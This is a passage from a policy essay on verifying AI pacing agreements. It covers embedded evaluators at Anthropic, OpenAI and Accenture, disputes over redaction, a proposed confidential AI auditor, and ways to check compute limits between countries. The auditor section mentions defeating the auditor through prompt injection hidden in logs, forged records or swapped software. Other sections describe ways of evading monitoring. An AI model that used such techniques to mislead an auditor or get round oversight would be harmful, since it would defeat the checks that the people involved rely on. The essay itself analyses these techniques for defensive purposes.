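METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "roughly two"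 would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed. That is roughly the level of capability at which Anthropic's remaining conditional promises to delay take effect. A company that judges whether it has crossed its own thresholds therefore also decides when its promises take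 effect, unless somebody with access can publicly disagree.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR's team had started.

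The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers can't see the six employees' work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

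Anthropic keeps three kinds of information off limits to evaluators: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Excluding customer data could matter a lot for pacing, because customer traffic is a good place to hide research. If companies promised to spend 70% of their compute on customers, as AI Futures Project suggests, the evaluators would have to take Anthropic's word for much of that spending. Architecture matters because a better design gets more capability from the same compute. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

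METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

NDTV describes three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

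The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. When the companies announced the partnership in September, they were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

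The best evidence about access at OpenAI, which pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, comes from a few weeks before the pledge. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, visited the company in August to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got, but investigators who missed the gaps might have left after two days with an incomplete record.

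### The auditor clause in the White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It also asks each company to set up an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* includes the text.

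This brings in Meta and xAI, which would need to take part in any industry-wide slowdown. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, not how fast it develops AI. A company could pass the audit while racing as fast as it can. Its rivals might also learn nothing from the result, because under the clause, reports go to the company's own board.

The Accord is voluntary. It creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could therefore choose a thorough evaluator and another a lenient one. But the signatories agreed to meet to establish standards, and they could use those meetings to decide what an auditor must see. Discussing that carries less legal risk than discussing release dates.

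### How bank supervision compares

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, though Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. A big bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators place supervisors inside it to spot dangerous bets early.

| | American bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | The company's invitation |
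| Who chooses the examiner | The regulator | The company |
| Who pays | The regulator, partly from fees that banks have to pay | Donors, with free use of AI from the company |
| What the public learns | Usually little about one bank's examination | METR's findings, with redactions |
| After a bad finding | The regulator can order changes | METR can publish it |

METR's findings are more public than a bank examiner's, which helps rivals that want to know whether a promise has held. The bank examiner has the advantage in almost every other respect, but even that isn't always enough to prevent a failure. Supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. An evaluator who finds a breach of a pacing agreement will need somebody else to act on it.

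Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few to audit a frontier developer. He says large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, whereas METR's six people will struggle just to keep up with the documents that employee-level access brings.

The evaluators can't read everything, but they may not need to. Suppose they read a random 5% of the relevant records. If a breach leaves a trace in only one record, they have a 5% chance of finding it. If it leaves traces in eight, the chance is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, which is just above the one-third needed to deter cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. With traces in 20, it is 64%. A large secret training run involves many people and machines, so it would probably leave far more traces than a researcher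 who quietly used a new model for an afternoon. These figures hold only if the evaluators choose which records to read, because a company that chose for them could leave out every record that contained a trace.

### Trade secrets and redactions

Critics say that "employee-like" access overstates what evaluators get, and that companies control too much of what the public hears. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. Amodei had already said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Some existing contracts also let a company block an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

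Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knows control their own methods, conclusions and publication decisions. But it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and METR's terms a week later were considerably better than strict editorial control.

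METR's study of Anthropic shows how much evidence a company can still keep out of a published assessment. The study was separate from the embedded team's work, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers who haven't seen it can't tell whether they would have agreed with METR's interpretation.

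Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also a good one, because publishing ways to speed up progress would work against a slowdown.

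Cotra argues the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge whether the evaluator did a good job. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

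How much redaction matters depends on how precise the promise is. If a company promises "no pretraining before January", a rival needs only a trustworthy yes or no, so redacting the details does little harm. But checking a promise that depends on whether AI has "dramatically" sped up research requires judgement, so the missing evidence is a serious problem.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. But some of the precautions under discussion would weaken the checks. Reuters reports that companies might have their own employees watch embedded teams at work, which could make staff less willing to speak openly. METR has asked for private interviews for this or a similar reason.

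Companies might also bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Applying this rule to whole organisations could be a mistake for a pacing agreement, because rivals could more easily compare reports if one evaluator asked them all the same questions. METR could keep most of that benefit without sharing secrets between companies by having a separate team at each developer, like its team at Anthropic, and preventing the teams from seeing each other's work.

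### Who the evaluators depend on

By Anthropic's standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they check or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. KSL reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). Bot Mutiny says METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. If that meant using Anthropic's models to examine Anthropic, it would be wise for METR to check a sample of the results by hand.

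Accenture is a harder case because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps other businesses deploy AI, and *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, by the blogger claudenews (2026), describes it as both a customer and a deployment partner of Anthropic. Experience with real customers may make Accenture a better evaluator, but it also gives Accenture a reason to avoid a finding that would upset those customers.

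Some people also doubt METR's independence because of its origins. It split off from the Alignment Research Center. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants for the Center in 2022, when Holden Karnofsky co-led the foundation. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. This tie is old and indirect, and METR's need for continued access seems a bigger problem.

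An evaluator that takes no money can still hold back if the company can refuse to invite it again. After their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

METR contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own acceleration, which is some evidence that METR isn't captured. But this was a fairly easy test, since McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR would find it harder to report that Anthropic had broken a pacing promise shortly before it sold shares to the public.

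A law could remove much of this pressure by requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators and letting someone other than the developer choose them. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In the meantime, an industry fund could pay for the evaluations, as long as no company could cut its contribution after a harsh report.

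### A confidential AI auditor

Even well-protected human evaluators remember what they have seen, and companies will still worry about where those evaluators work next. The confidential auditor on Forethought's list would replace the human evaluator with an AI system that does not retain what it is shown. Alder could use such an auditor, for example, to check whether Birch is keeping to a compute cap.

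1. Alder and Birch agree on the question, such as "Has Birch used more than 10^26 FLOP on any training run since 1 January?" They also agree on the possible answers (yes, no or can't tell) and on the program that will do the audit.
2. Birch gives the auditor full access to its logs, plans and internal messages, on a computer with no outside connection.
3. The auditor investigates and sends the same short report to both companies.
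4. The computer deletes Birch's data, along with the auditor's notes and working memory.

The auditor could read every record instead of 5% of them, and Alder would learn only the answer. But Alder could still work out the size of Birch's training run by asking about a different threshold each time, because ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. So the companies should settle the whole list of questions in advance.

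Forged data is probably the hardest problem. The auditor sees only what Birch gives it, and Birch has AI systems that could write months of false but consistent logs. Birch could send Alder a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day, which would reveal nothing about their contents but would expose any later change, such as one made after a dispute begins. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal entries that were false when Birch first recorded them.

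To catch that, the auditor needs evidence that Birch doesn't control, such as electricity bills, chip deliveries or readings from devices attached to the chips. A human evaluator in the building could also collect logs directly from the machines. METR's experience suggests that audits currently depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but the reviewers had to assume good faith on many claims and acknowledged that their methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

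Alder also needs proof that the agreed auditor is the program running, because Birch could swap it for one that always answers "no". Some processors can produce a signed fingerprint of the software they have loaded, which Alder could compare with the fingerprint of the agreed program. But Alder would have to trust the processor's maker, and researchers with physical access to a machine have broken protections like this. Birch would have that access if the computer were in its building. A neutral site with guards from both companies would be safer, though Birch would have to send its secrets there.

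A matching fingerprint shows that the right program is running, but it doesn't show that the program's judgement is sound. Birch could mislead the auditor by hiding commands in its logs, a technique called prompt injection. If Birch or Alder had trained the auditor's underlying model, the other would also worry that the model had a hidden bias.

Honest mistakes could do just as much damage. Suppose the auditor reports on four developers every week, or 208 times a year. If it wrongly accuses a developer in 1% of its reports, the chance of at least one false accusation that year is 1 − 0.99^208, or about 88%. Getting that below 10% would require an error rate of about one in 2,000. Until an auditor is that reliable, human evaluators should treat a "yes" as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of a breach.

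A company that already has embedded evaluators could test such an auditor before any rival relies on it. Somebody could plant forged logs among the real ones, and the evaluators and the AI could search the same records separately. The share of forgeries each one found would give rivals a rough detection rate, which they need to decide how large a deposit to demand.

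## Checking compliance between states

METR's staff can work inside Anthropic because the company invited them. A government is much less likely to let a rival's inspectors work in its most advanced laboratories, even if it intends to keep its promises. The inspectors could learn how its best models work and where its computing power is most vulnerable.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a trade-off between transparency and security has blocked most attempts to limit weapons. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it mustn't reveal so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. The rivals then keep arming, although both would be better off if they made a deal and kept to it.

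The earlier prisoner's dilemma can show how this happens. There, a shared slowdown was worth 8 to each side, a race was worth 4, and cheating was worth 10 if the rival didn't notice. The table adds an invented penalty for the secrets that inspections expose.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of exposed secrets | Keeping the deal | Cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 | 8 | 8.8 | The state cheats |
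| Unrestricted inspections | 60% | 5 | 3 | 1.4 | The state refuses the deal, because a race is worth 4 |
| Confidential inspections | 60% | 1 | 7 | 5.4 | The state signs and complies |

Confidential verification aims to let inspectors learn only whether a training run exceeded a limit. This can deter cheating while revealing little that would help the inspectors' own country win the race.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. On their account, it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and wasn't hiding weapons programmes. The obstruction kept inspectors from reassuring the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections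 that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each country could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

Compliance with AI agreements looks hard to check. An inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them and so take the model itself, which isn't possible with a missile. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology runs through the whole economy. The same AI chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a forbidden model or help plan a military campaign. However, an inspector can learn how much computation a chip did without learning how the model works, so compute is probably the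 easiest part of AI development to check without exposing secrets.

### Checking a limit on training compute

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors want to know whether one of them is complying. That country has a million AI chips like those in the earlier company example. A training run would need about 32,000 of these chips to exceed the limit within 90 days.

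*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the original scheme for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. Developers would keep records showing how training had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could collect a large number outside the system. Newer proposals keep much of this outline but add checks that don't depend on the chips' own records.

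The inspectors would start by finding the chips. New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The country would have to declare the chips it already had.

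Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip. If a country secretly moved 32,000 of its million registered chips, checking 100 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 96% chance of finding at least one chip missing. Cameras could monitor the chips between inspections.

A chip could also help prove its location by replying to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the server's signal must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

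Next, the country would declare what its chips had done, including the code, the data and saved copies of each model. As inside a company, the declared work would have to account for nearly all the chips' time. With five million chips instead of a million, a run that broke the limit would use only 0.6% of that time over 90 days, so a country with more chips would need more accurate records. Power meters could help find undeclared work. If a declared job took longer or used more electricity than it should have, the chips might have been doing something else as well.

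Inspectors could also record the data moving in and out of a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would do this without needing a processor both countries trust. The device is still a schematic design, and it would supply only raw evidence. Someone would have to compare the traffic with the declared work and decide whether the agreement allowed that work.

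Inspectors would check the declarations by repeating small parts of the training. They might take a copy of the model saved partway through, run the next segment with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If 5% of the segments were false, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% were false, the chance would drop to 45%.

The results can differ slightly even when the country is honest. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think developers can remove these differences when a finished model is answering users, for example by having it calculate with whole numbers. Forged records are a harder problem. A country might be able to construct saved copies that pass the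 test without doing the declared training. Researchers are still working on tests that would expose this.

Repeating the work requires the country's code, data and models, so both sides have to trust the computers that do it. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computing cluster. The inspecting country would supply and secure the machines, while the inspected country would control the space around them and limit what information leaves. A hard-coded program or an AI auditor could report only whether the records matched. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can also show that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs, but Baker and colleagues estimate that such a proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model normally.

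None of these checks would find a data centre that the country never declared. To find one, inspectors would need permit and sales records, informants and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That figure comes from a single test, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A 10-megawatt site could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment would look out of place there. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container.

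### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the main verification tools into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, from checking declared work to finding undeclared chips, so a country that evaded one layer could still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it could catch | Weak point | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration; locked chips could also refuse forbidden work at hidden sites | Hackers have often broken chip security, and the maker may be a rival | Limited versions exist; reliable ones need new designs and perhaps new chips |
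| Network taps | Data moving between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Encrypted data is useless without the key; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware | Both the taps and the methods for interpreting the data need development |
| Power and other physical sensors, combined with re-running | Missing chip time and results that inspectors can't reproduce | Measurements are imprecise, and forged records might pass | The sensors can be simple, but some of the methods are unsolved |
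| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that a willing member of staff knows about | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Stories that contradict each other or the records | Some people lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Breaches that spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Already in use, with unclear effectiveness |

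The verification layers that rely on people work best when a breach needs many participants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people knew. Secret projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more research. In a country that punishes whistleblowers harshly, each person's chance of reporting a breach could be far below 1%.

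Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, though they found plausible ways to deal with every problem they identified. The missing pieces include secure chip designs, software that can interpret network traffic, and reliable estimates of how much power a given job should use.

Most of the mechanisms Scher and Thiergart examined would need years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special verification hardware and installing it in data centres. The effort was small in 2025, when Baker and colleagues cited $4.1 million in grants for one family of hardware tools in 2024 and a further $2–10 million expected for such mechanisms.

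The LessWrong essay *If you can't trust then verify* explains a draft scheme for checking what happens inside a rival's data centre and claims that "we could stop racing ahead, any time we wanted to". That seems too strong because nobody has tested these tools against a determined government, though a country could accept cruder and more intrusive checks in the meantime.

### Inspectors in place of missing technology

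Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access lets inspectors check compliance when technical methods fall short. If a chip's location can't be verified remotely, an inspector can go and see the chip. If software can't show what a group of chips is doing, inspectors can examine the cables, install cameras, or confirm that the chips are switched off.

One fairly simple proposal would let a data centre serve users but not take part in a large training run. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that answer questions mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection between the group and the outside.

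Suppose that inspectors limit a connection to 10 megabytes a second and that each update to a model is 200 gigabytes. One update would take about five and a half hours to send, and 100,000 updates would take 63 years, although the same connection could carry more than two million words of text every second. If developers learned to train with a hundredth of the traffic, the 63 years would shrink to less than eight months, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as training methods improved.

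A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines several of these methods, including inspectors, power measurements, re-run jobs and slow connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with a similar limitation at nuclear sites by using round-the-clock cameras.

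Inspectors who can examine every cable may learn much more than whether a country is keeping to a compute limit, so using them instead of technology brings back Coe and Vaynman's dilemma. Governments might accept such inspections after a frightening accident but refuse them in ordinary times. Better technology would therefore make an agreement possible with less political will, and would be most useful to countries that want a deal but fear spies.

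### Chips made by a rival

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could reduce the access inspectors need. A chip with secure boot runs only approved control software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of each job. Other mechanisms could enforce the rules as well as check them. For example, a chip might slow down unless it regularly received a new licence, so chips at a hidden site would soon become almost useless.

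The history of chip security isn't reassuring. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. A government could bring far more money and expertise to an attack. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

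Even if a chip has no known flaws, the country that didn't make it may not trust it. If China uses American chips, it might fear that the licensing system contains a hidden off switch or that the reporting system can steal its models. If China uses its own chips, American inspectors might fear that the chips have a hidden mode that leaves forbidden work out of the record. Each country would want to examine the other's designs, but those designs are valuable secrets.

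Separate monitoring devices are easier for rivals to trust, because they can be much simpler than an AI chip. The two countries could agree on an open design, watch the factory make the devices, and take a random sample apart. They could also keep the devices off the internet, so that neither side could use them to send out secrets or sabotage the data centre remotely. But precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, or millions in total. One device for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave more room for a secret run.

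A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, sometimes in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. That is fast for new security hardware and would leave little time to test it against attacks.

Baker and colleagues describe a licensing system in which the inspected country issues licences from a few known chips while inspectors watch. The rival would see which chips had received licences but couldn't shut them down. The inspected country might accept this more readily than a system that gave its rival control over its chips, but the arrangement would only reveal a breach, not prevent it.

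### What several imperfect checks add up to

Suppose power readings, re-run jobs and staff interviews each have a 50% chance of catching a breach. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of breaches, so together they catch 87.5%. That is much higher than the one-third chance of detection that deterred cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so verification can be useful without being perfect, as long as it catches a breach in time.

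The checks might share a weakness, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the country has found one trick that defeats all of them, such as moving the whole project to a secret site with its own staff. The chance of detection is then 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%. Adding three more checks with the same weakness would raise it only to 79%, while removing the weakness would raise it to 87.5%. This favors combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as a sensor and a whistleblower, over buying several kinds of sensor.

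The checks also have to cover every way of cheating. If inspectors would catch 87.5% of breaches at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, a state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, so money spent on watching declared chips more closely may achieve little.

More checks mean more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly report a breach in 5% of inspections, at least one will do so in about 14% of inspections.

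### Hidden sites and smaller training runs

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to exceed the 10^26 limit, assuming the same chip speed as before. The last column shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model two years later, if algorithms improved threefold each year.

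| Hidden chips | How visible the site is | Time to break the limit now | Time for an equal model in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it deliberately | 9½ months | 32 days |
| 1,000 | Looks much like an ordinary building | 8 years | 10½ months |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 79 years | 9 years |

At first, satellites can detect most sites that are large enough to matter. Two years later, a site with 1,000 chips could matter, and satellites would probably miss it. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because 100 hidden chips could reach even the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in nine and a half months. The treaty therefore proposes monitoring clusters of more than about 16 H100 chips, which means inspecting many more places.

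Nobody knows how many existing chips a register would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but they would be enough to equip several large secret sites.

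The best way to limit hidden chips is to control new ones early. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the number that could be hidden stops growing, and old chips gradually fail or become too slow to compete. A hidden site also needs builders, electricity and cooling, so some people will know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites would miss it, but building it might require one of the few companies that know how, and someone there could report it.

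A country could also spread one training run over many small sites. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could together exceed the 10^26 limit in 83 days, if they worked as efficiently as one large site. Each site would use about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to spot reliably. Slow connections between the sites would probably reduce their efficiency, but even at half speed the run would take less than six months.

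Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. The seven sites would still need 35,000 chips, and random checks would probably reveal that many missing from a register of a million. Keeping outside connections slow would help at declared sites. Neither measure would work if people could train dangerous models by combining ordinary gaming computers, because no government could realistically inspect them all.

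Verification can't enforce a fixed limit on AI capability forever. Baker and colleagues think its role is to monitor frontier AI long enough for countries to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Restrictions on chip production, and perhaps on large algorithmic experiments, could give countries more time, but with major drawbacks.

Openly released models are a separate gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a limit on new training runs doesn't affect existing copies. Users can also improve a published model with much less compute than it took to train. The draft treaty limits this further training to 10^23 FLOP, but 100 chips in a container could do that in a month.

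Inspectors can't recover model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The countries could still agree not to publish models above a certain level of capability, and anyone could check compliance by looking for new releases. The rule would have to start before a dangerous model appeared, and unreleased models would need strong protection against theft. Until then, an uninspected group can use at least the best openly released model. A verified limit would still slow progress beyond that model's capabilities.

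### The Joint Verification Experiment

Supporters of AI verification often compare it to nuclear arms control. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter Amodo, argues that verification technology supported nuclear agreements and could let the US and China pace AI without naively trusting each other. One Cold War episode is especially relevant because the two sides tested their verification tools together before ratifying a treaty.

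In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty was not ratified for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. Seismometers could record an explosion from far away, but an explosion of a given size produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others. The Americans wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable, and they could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which required less access.

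In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory. The first test took place in Nevada in August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. The scientists used both methods, so they could compare the results and adjust their seismic estimates for the local rock. The two governments signed a detailed verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

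A similar experiment for AI could use two small data centres with ordinary chips and no secret models. Each host would run both declared jobs and hidden training runs, and the visitors would try to find the hidden ones. Afterwards, both sides would know how many hidden runs each method had caught and how often it had raised a false alarm. They could also let hackers attack the monitoring devices. Neither country would have to limit its AI development first, and the results would replace the invented 50% in the arithmetic above with a measured figure.

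Some smaller trials are already possible. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on protected hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to practise checks that a later agreement might need. It classes on-site inspections as established but invasive, and audits of the computing power cloud companies provide to customers as novel. Export checks would usefully test chip tracking, but a buyer that wants more chips has a stronger reason to cooperate than a government hiding a military project.

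The 1988 precedent has limits. A nuclear test shakes the ground at a known place and time, while a training run can happen quietly in any suitable building. Relations between the two countries were also improving, so the experiment may have been a result of political trust as much as a cause of it. Even then, the treaty took effect more than two years after the first joint measurement. If AI begins to speed up its own development, governments that wait for an agreement before testing verification tools may have less time than that.

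## Responding to incidents and breaches

The other parties have to detect a breach and respond to it within the breakout time, which is how long the cheat needs to turn the breach into a decisive gain. Suppose inspectors need three months to detect a secret training run, and the other parties need two more to agree on a response and carry it out. They would have three months to spare if the breakout time were eight months, but would be a month too late if it were four, however good their evidence was.

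Deciding a month sooner how to respond to a breach is worth as much as detecting it a month sooner with better sensors, and may be much cheaper. Governments have often been slow to decide. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006.

### How long a breakout might take

Nobody has measured a breakout time for AI, but estimates of the gaps between developers give some idea. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

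These gaps differ from breakout times because a leader that cheats already has a head start, while a laggard has to catch up first. The table assumes that everyone else has paused and that a lead worth eight months of normal progress is decisive.

| Who cheats | Breakout time at normal speed | Breakout time if AI doubles the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| A country six months ahead | 2 months | 1 month |
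| A country six months behind | 14 months | 7 months |
| A company three months ahead | 5 months | 2½ months |
| A company three months behind | 11 months | 5½ months |

A five-month response would be fast enough against either laggard, but too slow against the leading country and at best a tie with the leading company. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and move more slowly, but even at half the normal speed the leading country would need only four months. On these numbers, China has more reason than the United States to worry about detecting cheating too late, although American debate concentrates on whether China would cheat.

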